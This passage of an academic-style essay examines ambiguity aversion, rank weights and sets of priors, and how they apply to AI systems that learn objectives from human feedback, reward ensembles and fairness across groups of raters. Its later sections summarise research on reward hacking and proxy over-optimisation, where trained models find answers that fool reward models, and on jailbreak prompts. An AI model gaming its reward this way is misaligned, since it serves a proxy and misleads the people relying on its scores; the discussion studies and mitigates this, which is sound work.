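Ambiguity-averse agents can reply that the coin is useful to them because it removes the ambiguity. This reply requires them to evaluate the whole plan before the toss. Whichever side the coin lands on, the agent is left with an option whose worst case is 1/4. If it takes the worst case after each result and then averages over the coin, the plan is worth only 1/4. To value the plan at 1/2, the agent has to value the toss more than either of its possible results, and so violate state dominance, as ex ante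 egalitarians do.

As K. R. W. Brewer noticed, Raiffa's argument also requires that the agent be free to bet on either side. An agent who can only preserve a wetland or do nothing has no opposite bet to mix in. A coin toss between A and B doesn't help either. Its expected scores under the three hypotheses are 6.5, 5 and 2, which give a Gini-weighted score of 3.5, halfway between A's 3 and B's 4. Mixing helps only when some hypothesis ranks low for one option and higher for the other.

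In the table's last column, the scores for fairness and risk aversion are the same as in the foundation's earlier choice between a wetland and a fresco.

| Motive | A when the chances are known | A after the evidence for hypothesis 1 | One option outright, then a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, with fixed rank weights | 3 | 3 | 1/4, then 1/2 (ex ante) or 1/4 (ex post) |
| Risk aversion, with r(p) = p² | 3 | 8.77 | 1/4, then 1/4 |
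| Ambiguity aversion, judged before the toss | 5 | 8.5 | 1/4, then 1/2 |

No two rows are the same. The coin test is the least reliable, because its result depends on when the agent applies its weights. The effect of known chances clearly separates ambiguity aversion from the other two motives. Fixed rank weights match ambiguity aversion only while the agent has no evidence that favours any hypothesis over another.

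### Whether distrust of credences justifies caution

Ellsberg described ambiguity as depending on the amount, type, reliability and unanimity of a person's information. By that standard, credences in value hypotheses are about as ambiguous as any, because there are no past frequencies to consult and well-informed philosophers disagree. An agent that reports a credence of 1/3 in each of three theories may do so only because it has too little information to choose other numbers.

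Scholars disagree about whether this makes caution rational. Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, cites Gilboa and colleagues as arguing that ambiguity aversion is sometimes more rational than neutrality. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein think it is generally irrational. Fleurbaey thinks it may be permissible in choices for oneself but not in social evaluation. There is also evidence that some of the aversion comes from how experimenters ask the question. Several experiments found much less of it when people priced each bet separately than when they directly compared a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds.

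Stefánsson argues that ambiguity aversion is a form of risk aversion, but doesn't argue at length that it is rational. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, while another has either two heads or two tails. Many people have the same credence in heads for both coins but would pay more to bet on the first. The expected chance of winning is 1/2 for both bets, but with the second coin the actual chance is either 0 or 1. Someone who prefers the first coin is avoiding a spread in chances, just as a risk-averse investor avoids a spread in returns.

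This account changes the motive when we apply it to value hypotheses. A value hypothesis is already true or false, much as the second coin already has two heads or two tails. If the chance of something already settled is 0 or 1, a bet on a hypothesis has the widest possible spread in chances, however good the agent's evidence is. More research could change the agent's credence, but only certainty would remove the spread. An agent cautious for this reason cares about the difference between a settled fact and a chancy event, so refining its credences wouldn't reassure it.

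Stefánsson mainly aims to revise Buchak's argument about the veil of ignorance. Buchak's rule can't represent ambiguity aversion. But if ambiguity aversion is a reasonable kind of caution, Buchak's Risk Principle requires the observer behind the veil to be averse to ambiguity. The principle Stefánsson derives lets the value of each person's position depend on the whole distribution, and it doesn't use rank weights. In one example, belonging to the better-off half of the population has a utility of 9 considered alone, but 3 given that the other half is worse off.

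Egalitarians can accept this about people, because the worse-off half exists. The parallel for hypotheses would be that A's score of 9 under hypothesis 1 counts for less because A would have had no value under hypothesis 3. If hypothesis 1 is true, it is hard to see what could have reduced the value of A's results. Stefánsson also acknowledges that a reader could take the argument as a reason to distrust the veil of ignorance, since its conclusion changes so much with the assumptions about probability.

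### Ambiguity in impartial evaluation

Bradley (2022), in *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, argues that even weak conditions on an impartial evaluator leave no room for ambiguity aversion. The evaluator ranks prospects for several people without necessarily knowing how likely the possible states of the world are. Bradley imposes three conditions:

- Outcome Anonymity: within a state, it makes no difference which person has which level of well-being.
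- State Dominance: the same condition that rules out a preference for Diamond's coin toss.
- Pareto for Equivalent Outcomes: the evaluator follows what is better for each person, at least when the two prospects have the same levels of well-being in each state and differ only in who has them, or when everybody is equal in every state.

The Pareto condition, anonymity and State Dominance conflict with ambiguity aversion in a case based on Ellsberg's two urns. Suppose Ann wins a prize if a ball is red and Bob wins it if the ball is black. The evaluator can draw from an urn with 50 balls of each colour or from one with unknown proportions. If known chances are better for a person than unknown ones, the first urn is better for both Ann and Bob, so by the Pareto condition it is better overall. But exactly one of them wins whichever urn is used and whichever ball is drawn. By anonymity it doesn't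 matter who wins, so by State Dominance the two urns are equally good. The evaluator has to give up one of the conditions or stop treating known chances as better for Ann and Bob.

Bradley finds that the conditions also require the Sure-Thing Principle, under which a result that two options share in some state should not affect the choice between them. Buchak's rule violates this principle, so an evaluator who accepts the conditions can't apply the rule to people's prospects either.

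These are strong results about people, but they don't transfer directly to value hypotheses. If we replace Ann and Bob with two hypotheses, anonymity requires an option worth 1 under the first to be exactly as good as an option worth 1 under the second. An agent has no reason to accept that if its evidence favours one of the hypotheses. Without anonymity, the argument about the urns fails. Ambiguity aversion about hypotheses is therefore compatible with Bradley's results, although those results make it harder to justify by analogy with impartial concern for people.

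### The costs of learning

Bradley also reports the familiar objections that ambiguity aversion leads people to refuse free information and to depart from their own plans. Both problems can arise for an agent with the 1/9 to 5/9 set of priors.

Suppose the agent must choose between A and an option S, which is worth 6.6 under hypotheses 1 and 2 and 0 under hypothesis 3. At first A scores 3 and S scores 6.6 × 4/9, or 2.93, so the agent prefers A. It then learns that hypothesis 3 is false and updates every prior. The probability of hypothesis 1 now ranges from 1/6 to 5/6, so A's lowest expected value is 6 + (3 × 1/6) = 6.5. S is now certain to provide 6.6, so the agent switches to S.

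If the agent had learnt that hypothesis 3 was true, A and S would both have been worthless. So at the start, the agent prefers A to S, but can foresee that it will choose S if it learns that hypothesis 3 is false, which is the only case where the choice matters. If an adviser offers to tell it whether hypothesis 3 is true before it chooses, it should refuse by its present standards, because accepting would replace a plan worth 3 with one worth 2.93.

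The agent could update in another way. Machina and Siniscalchi describe the Dempster-Shafer rule, which revises the capacity itself. If E is what the agent has learnt, the new capacity of a set H is:

[v((H and E) or not E) − v(not E)] / [1 − v(not E)]

When the agent learns that hypothesis 3 is false, the new capacity of hypothesis 1 is (4/9 − 1/9) / (1 − 1/9), or 3/8. A then scores 7.125, so the agent keeps its original choice. But the reversal returns if S is worth 6.9 instead of 6.6, because the agent then prefers S beforehand, by 3.07 to 3, and A afterwards. If the agent instead recalculated the Gini weights for two hypotheses, A would score 6.75. The agent therefore has three possible scores for A after learning the same fact, and the original rank weights don't determine which to use.

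Machina and Siniscalchi note that every way of updating ambiguity-sensitive preferences leads to inconsistency in some example. This is a serious problem for an agent that expects to keep learning about values, but risk aversion has a similar problem. Suppose A and a rival option are both worth 20 under hypothesis 3, and the rival is worth 7 under the other two. With equal credences and r(p) = p², a risk-averse agent at first prefers A, by 8.56 to 8.44. After learning that hypothesis 3 is false, it prefers the rival, by 7 to 6.75. Maximizing expected value avoids these reversals because it satisfies the Sure-Thing Principle. An ambiguity-averse or risk-averse agent could also avoid them by committing to a plan, as Zhao recommended for a long series of gambles, but it would then sometimes have to act against its current judgement.

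### What rank weights add to a set of priors

An agent with a set of priors must still decide how cautious to be about them, and judging each option by its worst case is only one possibility. Across the set of priors from 1/9 to 5/9, A's expected value ranges from 3 to 7. An agent that considers only the worst case chooses B. An agent that gives the worst case a weight of 3/4 and the best case 1/4 values A at 4, the same as B. Truman Bewley proposed that an agent should prefer one option to another only when every prior supports the preference. On that view neither A nor B is better, and Bewley suggests that the agent should stick with what it was already going to do.

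Sometimes we can't tell from an agent's choices alone how much of its caution comes from its priors and how much from its attitude to them. Suppose someone thinks the 90-ball urn could contain from 0 to 60 black balls, and gives the worst case a weight of 2/3 and the best case 1/3. She values a bet on black at 2/9 of the prize. So does a person who considers only the worst case but is sure that at least 20 balls are black. Rank weights combine priors and caution in the same way. If an agent reports only its weights, we can't tell whether it has wide priors and moderate caution or narrower priors and complete caution.

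Ellsberg's rule separates rank weights from ambiguity aversion better. The agent estimates the probabilities and decides how confident to be in that estimate. It then scores an option by multiplying the expected value on the estimate by the confidence, and adding the lowest expected value on any other reasonable prior multiplied by one minus the confidence. With equal credences, a confidence of 0.6 and every prior allowed, A scores (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 0) = 3. In this case the rule gives the same scores as rank weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the agent's best estimate is instead 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A scores 3.78, and no fixed rank weights can reproduce the rule.

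The same happens to the 1/9 to 5/9 set after the strong evidence for hypothesis 1. A's worst case was then 8.5, while an option with the same scores in reverse (0 under hypothesis 1, 6 under hypothesis 2 and 9 under hypothesis 3) has a worst case of about 0.05. Any OWA formula must give the two options the same overall value, because both have the scores 9, 6 and 0. An agent can update a set of priors on new evidence, but rank weights can represent that set only when the hypotheses are interchangeable.

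Rank weights are therefore at most a convenient summary of one kind of ignorance. An agent with no reason to favour any hypothesis can use them to find its worst case by sorting the scores, without searching through the priors. The agent must still explain the size of the weights. The Gini weights imply that each of the three hypotheses has a probability between 1/9 and 5/9. Someone who says she has too little evidence to settle on a credence of 1/3 also needs evidence for those limits, including a reason why the probability of hypothesis 3 couldn't be 1/20.

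## When value hypotheses also stand for people

So far the agent has known that its list contains only value hypotheses and that exactly one of them is true. An AI system that learns its objectives from people may not know what its list contains. The list can include Ann's values, Bob's values, and two rival guesses about what Ann values. Ann and Bob both exist, but only one of the guesses can be correct. A low score under Bob's values may mean that Bob loses out, whereas a low score under a mistaken guess about Ann harms nobody.

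### How people end up on a list of hypotheses

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to get high scores from that model. The standard statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each answer y a single score r(y) and treats disagreement as chance. The probability that a rater prefers y to z is

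1 / (1 + e^(r(z) − r(y)))

If 80% of raters choose y over z, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap is the same whether every rater mildly prefers y and errs one time in five, or four-fifths firmly prefer y and the rest firmly prefer z. If only 60% choose y, the gap is 0.41. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that this model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap. Micha (2025) objects in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the model assumes a common truth that everyone perceives imperfectly, although people can legitimately differ in their values.

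*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 unit each from the extra text, while the others gain 10 each. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 1.2, but four-fifths of the comparisons favor leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these, however many it has.

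It can be hard to tell whether a disagreement reflects different values or error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post, where a two-to-one split could mean that one of them misread the post. Some newer reward models predict a spread of scores for each answer as well as a mean. Fang and colleagues show that comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They add two labels per answer, recording whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. But even an accurate spread could come from either different values or error. Asking the same raters again would help, since a rater who reverses her choice was probably unsure, while two raters who repeat their opposing choices really do disagree.

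Even a stable disagreement doesn't establish that both raters have claims. Contractors who disagree about whether a medical answer is accurate are more like witnesses, at most one of whom is right, whereas customers who want different things from a chatbot are all affected by what it does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors implicitly combines preferences in a way that need not reflect society's. A developer has to know what the raters were judging, and on whose behalf, before deciding whether their disagreement calls for fairness.

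### Ann, Bob and two hypotheses

Suppose an assistant is helping Ann and Bob plan the next few years. It has a credence of 1/2 in each of two hypotheses about what makes a life go well. Only achievement counts under hypothesis 1, and only pleasure counts under hypothesis 2. Option C has Ann train as a concert pianist while Bob lives at the beach. Option D gives both a modest mixture of work and leisure. Option E has both train as concert pianists.

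| Option | Hypothesis 1: Ann, Bob | Hypothesis 2: Ann, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| C | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| D | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| E | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Under C, one of two real people, Ann or Bob, is certain to do badly while the other does well, although nobody knows which. The premises of the fairness argument therefore hold. Under E, Ann and Bob face the same risk and always end up equally well off.

If the assistant applies the two-person Gini weights of 3/4 and 1/4 within each hypothesis, C scores (3/4 × 0) + (1/4 × 10) = 2.5 under both. E scores 10 under hypothesis 1 and 0 under hypothesis 2, for an average of 5. D scores 4, so the assistant ranks E first and C last.

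If the assistant puts all four numbers for each option into one list and applies the four-position Gini weights, C and E both score (3/16 × 10) + (1/16 × 10) = 2.5, and D scores highest with 4. C and E would tie under any other pooled weights too, because both contain two 10s and two 0s, so pooling can't distinguish a certain inequality between two people from an uncertainty that they share.

| Procedure | C | D | E |
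|---|---|---|---|
| Gini weights over people, then expectation over hypotheses | 2.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Gini weights over all four numbers | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Expectation for each person, then Gini weights over people | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Gini weights over people, then Gini weights over hypotheses | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

The last row gives the same scores as pooling, so an assistant that is cautious about hypotheses might also reject E. But this assistant has separate weights for people and hypotheses, and can change one set without changing the other. With milder hypothesis weights of 0.55 and 0.45, E scores 4.5 and beats D, while C still scores 2.5. Pooling uses one set of weights for both, so it can't combine strong aversion to inequality with weak aversion to uncertainty. Like any rule with fixed rank weights, it also ignores credences, so E's pooled score would stay at 2.5 even if the credence in hypothesis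 1 rose to 0.9.

To keep people and hypotheses separate, the assistant needs each hypothesis to cover everyone. Suppose it has three guesses about what Ann values and three about what Bob values. A complete hypothesis combines one guess about each person, so there are nine hypotheses rather than six. Each gives a score for Ann and a score for Bob. The assistant can then apply fairness to the two scores within each hypothesis and assign credence across the nine hypotheses.

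### Methods for groups of people

A method can more easily tell differences between people from noise if it records who made each comparison. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) start with several reward models and assign each person to the one that best predicts their choices. They retrain each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing. They then train the language model to improve the score of whichever group is currently doing worst.

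In their larger experiments, GPT-4 simulated users from two groups with different tastes. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted about 70% of one group's choices correctly and 67% of the other's. When the second group was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42% for the first group and rose to 72% for the second. In one test, a chatbot trained on the ten-to-one data beat the original chatbot in 55% of comparisons judged by the majority's taste, but only 45% judged by the minority's. The maximin version won 57.5% by the majority's taste and 60% by the minority's. Real people may be harder to sort into groups than simulated users with two fixed tastes.

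The maximin step also requires levels that can be compared across groups, which raters' choices don't provide. Fang and colleagues note that such choices determine Bradley-Terry scores only up to an added constant. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) avoids mixing groups' scales by comparing each answer's reward with the past rewards of its own preference group, and reports faster learning and higher rewards than the standard method. But this sets each group's zero at its own past average, so it can't show which group is worse off.

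*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* applies Gini weights without retraining the original agent. A second network estimates how each action would affect the weighted total, and the method makes actions with better estimates more likely. It averages each party's returns before applying the weights, as in the third row of the table, on the grounds that averaging the weighted totals can't guarantee fairness. For Ann and Bob, this would give C a score of 5, as if C were perfectly fair. That may be reasonable when who does well is random in each episode, because their totals even out over time, but not when it depends on which hypothesis is true. If achievement is all that matters, C favours Ann every time.

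Being poorly understood can itself be a disadvantage. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) allocates limited human feedback among personas using a welfare function of how well the training data represent each one. If an assistant has a good model of Ann's values and a poor one of Bob's, collecting more feedback from Bob may be fairer to him. The assistant owes this to Bob whichever guess about his values is correct.

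### Methods for one uncertain objective

Engineers also use worst-case rules when there is only one objective to find. They train several reward models and compare the scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarises earlier work in which engineers optimised the average score, the lowest score or a score adjusted for uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the lowest of several estimates of the same true reward. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes models that predict upper and lower limits for that reward. The Bayesian methods for imitation learning discussed earlier are another example.

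More data should bring such estimates together. But Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the spread their method predicts may remain even with unlimited data, because it represents what they call hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. This includes a rater's identity and changes in a single rater's mood.

They tested the method on a dataset in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. An ordinary reward model trained on all the comparisons preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to make chatbots misbehave. Scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The method is risk-averse in form, but the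 developers wanted answers to be both helpful and harmless, and neither objective was a hypothesis that might turn out to be false.

The same caution might not help the low-income students. Mentioning the Pell Grant changes their position by +10 and everyone else's by −1, while leaving it out changes nothing. Maximizing the lowest change therefore means leaving it out. But suppose that high-income students are at level 20 and low-income students at level 2 when the grant isn't mentioned. Mentioning it gives levels of 19 and 12, so maximizing the lowest level means including it. A reward model trained only on comparisons has no access to those levels.

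Other methods give low scores extra weight without ranking them. In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) double harmlessness scores below a threshold and take logarithms of those above it, so further gains count for less. They then add the helpfulness score. Excluding ties, a judge model preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained on the plain sum 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. This is evidence for transforming scores according to how low they are, as the square roots did for the Priority View, but not particularly for weighting them by rank.

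Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, offer both interpretations of such a rule. Avoiding very low scores is conservative if each objective represents a moral system, and fair if each represents a person's preferences. Their best function learned faster than an earlier threshold method on three of four benchmark tasks. This result can't support one interpretation over the other, because the function makes the same choices whatever its inputs represent.

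*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) combines the two kinds of disagreement in a single discount. The method discounts a reward more when the value estimates in an ensemble disagree, and also when human ratings vary. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The raters were simulated, and the method treats their ratings as noisy readings of one reward. With real customers, it could suppress information that a minority needs. The effects of mentioning the Pell Grant have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, so the discount might be large even if every customer reported their interests perfectly.

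### When the difference begins to matter

Stuart Armstrong's post *Probabilities, weights, sums* helps explain why confusing people with hypotheses can go unnoticed. Suppose an agent maximises ½R₁ + ½R₂, where R₁ and R₂ are reward functions. The halves might be the probabilities that each function is correct, or the relative importance of two functions that both count. If the agent won't learn anything more about the reward functions, it should do the same thing in either case.

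This equivalence holds for plain averages. C scores 5, D scores 4 and E scores 5 whether the assistant averages first over people or over hypotheses. With rank weights, the distinction between people and hypotheses matters even when there is nothing left to learn.

Whether the value functions represent hypotheses or people also matters to an agent that maximizes their average, once it can learn. Suppose one action scores 10 under R₁ and 0 under R₂, another does the reverse, and a compromise scores 6 under both. Without more information, the agent should choose the compromise, since each of the others averages 5. Now suppose the agent can ask which function is correct, but asking lowers its score by 1. If only one function is correct, the agent should ask, because it will then score 10 − 1 = 9. If R₁ represents Ann and R₂ represents Bob, there is no such fact to discover, and the agent should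 still choose the compromise. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) similarly proves that when a language model's objective can vary, choosing an answer after observing the objective can do strictly better on average than fixing the weights during training.

An agent can also learn the wrong thing if it treats people's separate interests as evidence about which single hypothesis is true. Suppose 60 of 100 customers prefer one policy and 40 prefer another. The agent assumes that one policy is truly better, starts with even odds, and thinks each customer independently has an 80% chance of being right. Each preference for the first policy multiplies its odds by 4, and each preference for the second divides them by 4. The first policy's 20 extra supporters therefore raise its odds to 4²⁰ to 1, or about a trillion to one. This conclusion would be reasonable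 if all the customers were judging the same fact, but if each was reporting what is good for them, the agent has wrongly taken the majority's size as evidence that the other 40 are mistaken, and it will give their interests almost no weight.

Fixed rank weights would protect the 40 in this case because they don't respond to credences. This is an advantage when an entry represents real people, but it means ignoring good evidence when the entries are rival hypotheses about one fact.

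### Whether imperfect proxies justify rank weights

Another argument for rank weights doesn't depend on anyone having a claim. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that optimising a proxy is dangerous even when the reward model is accurate on average. Averaging several reward models helps only partly. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes how a system trained on the average quickly finds answers that some models in the ensemble score too highly but others don't. If an answer's highest score is the one most likely to be wrong, giving that score less weight could make the choice more reliable.

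The table shows four invented answers, each scored by three reward models.

| Answer | Scores | True value | Mean | Gini weights | Middle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Fools one model | 15, 5, 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.56 | 5 |
| One model underrates it | 9, 9, 1 | 9 | 6.33 | 4.56 | 9 |
| Fools every model | 9, 9, 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Gini weights rank the sound answer above the one that a single model overrates, but the plain mean does not. This kind of caution can therefore be useful without appealing to fairness. But ranking by the middle score also gets this comparison right, and unlike the Gini weights, it doesn't mark down a good answer that one model underrates. The protection comes from discounting the inflated score of 15, which doesn't require extra weight on the lowest score. A defender of falling weights can reply that a search finds overrated answers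 and passes over underrated ones, so the loss from excessive caution is less worrying. How much less depends on how often a good answer gets one very low score.

None of the rules helps with the last answer, which scores 9 under all of them. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that an ensemble's scores and disagreements can't reveal an error that all its members share. Detecting such an error requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

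They also calculate how much an ensemble's average improves on a single model. If J models have errors of the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, the average is as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth just under 2. Engineers who train reward models on similar data can therefore add many entries to the list without adding much protection.

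The case for looking at the lowest score is stronger if one of the candidates is exactly right, because an option's true value then can't be below its lowest score. Maximin therefore guarantees at least that much. Softer rank weights don't offer the same guarantee, since Option A had a Gini score of 3 but could have turned out to be worth 0. Ensembles rarely contain an exactly right candidate, because each member is an imperfect estimate and the truth may lie outside them all. If none of the robot's candidate reward functions in *Inverse Reward Design* had punished lava, looking at the worst case would not have helped.

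A larger set of candidates is more likely to contain the truth, but it also makes the agent more cautious. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their method. There is no established way to choose how strongly the candidates must correlate with the proxy, and they used a search to select correlations from 0.3 to 0.9 for different environments. They also tried a narrower set, limited to weighted sums of known features. Training with this set produced the best worst-case results within it, but performance declined when the evaluation used features missing from training. In their language-model test, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the reference policy.

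An agent that understands how its scores go wrong may not need a special rule. Suppose true quality is normally distributed around 0, and each score adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same mean and variance. An answer with a score of 8 has an expected quality of 4, and an agent that maximises expected quality would already make this correction. In the table, an agent with a high credence that the first model has been fooled would value the second answer at close to 4 or 5, even without risk aversion. Rank weights may still be a useful shortcut when nobody can model the errors well.

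But how strong that shortcut should be depends on how hard the agent searches. Afrin and Shihab derive a limit on the expected overstatement of the winning answer. For a fixed error distribution, the part of that limit due to search grows with √(log K), where K is the number of answers considered, so going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises it by a factor of about 1.7. Fixed rank weights don't adjust for this. And if somebody asks an agent to choose between A and B, the agent has hardly searched, so protecting against overstatement from search gives it little reason to favour B.

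The reasoning also changes if the three reward models represent three groups of users. A score of 15 may then be accurate, because the first group likes the answer that much. In that case, giving the 15 less weight would not correct a mistake, and could be justified only by how badly the answer serves the group that scored it 4.
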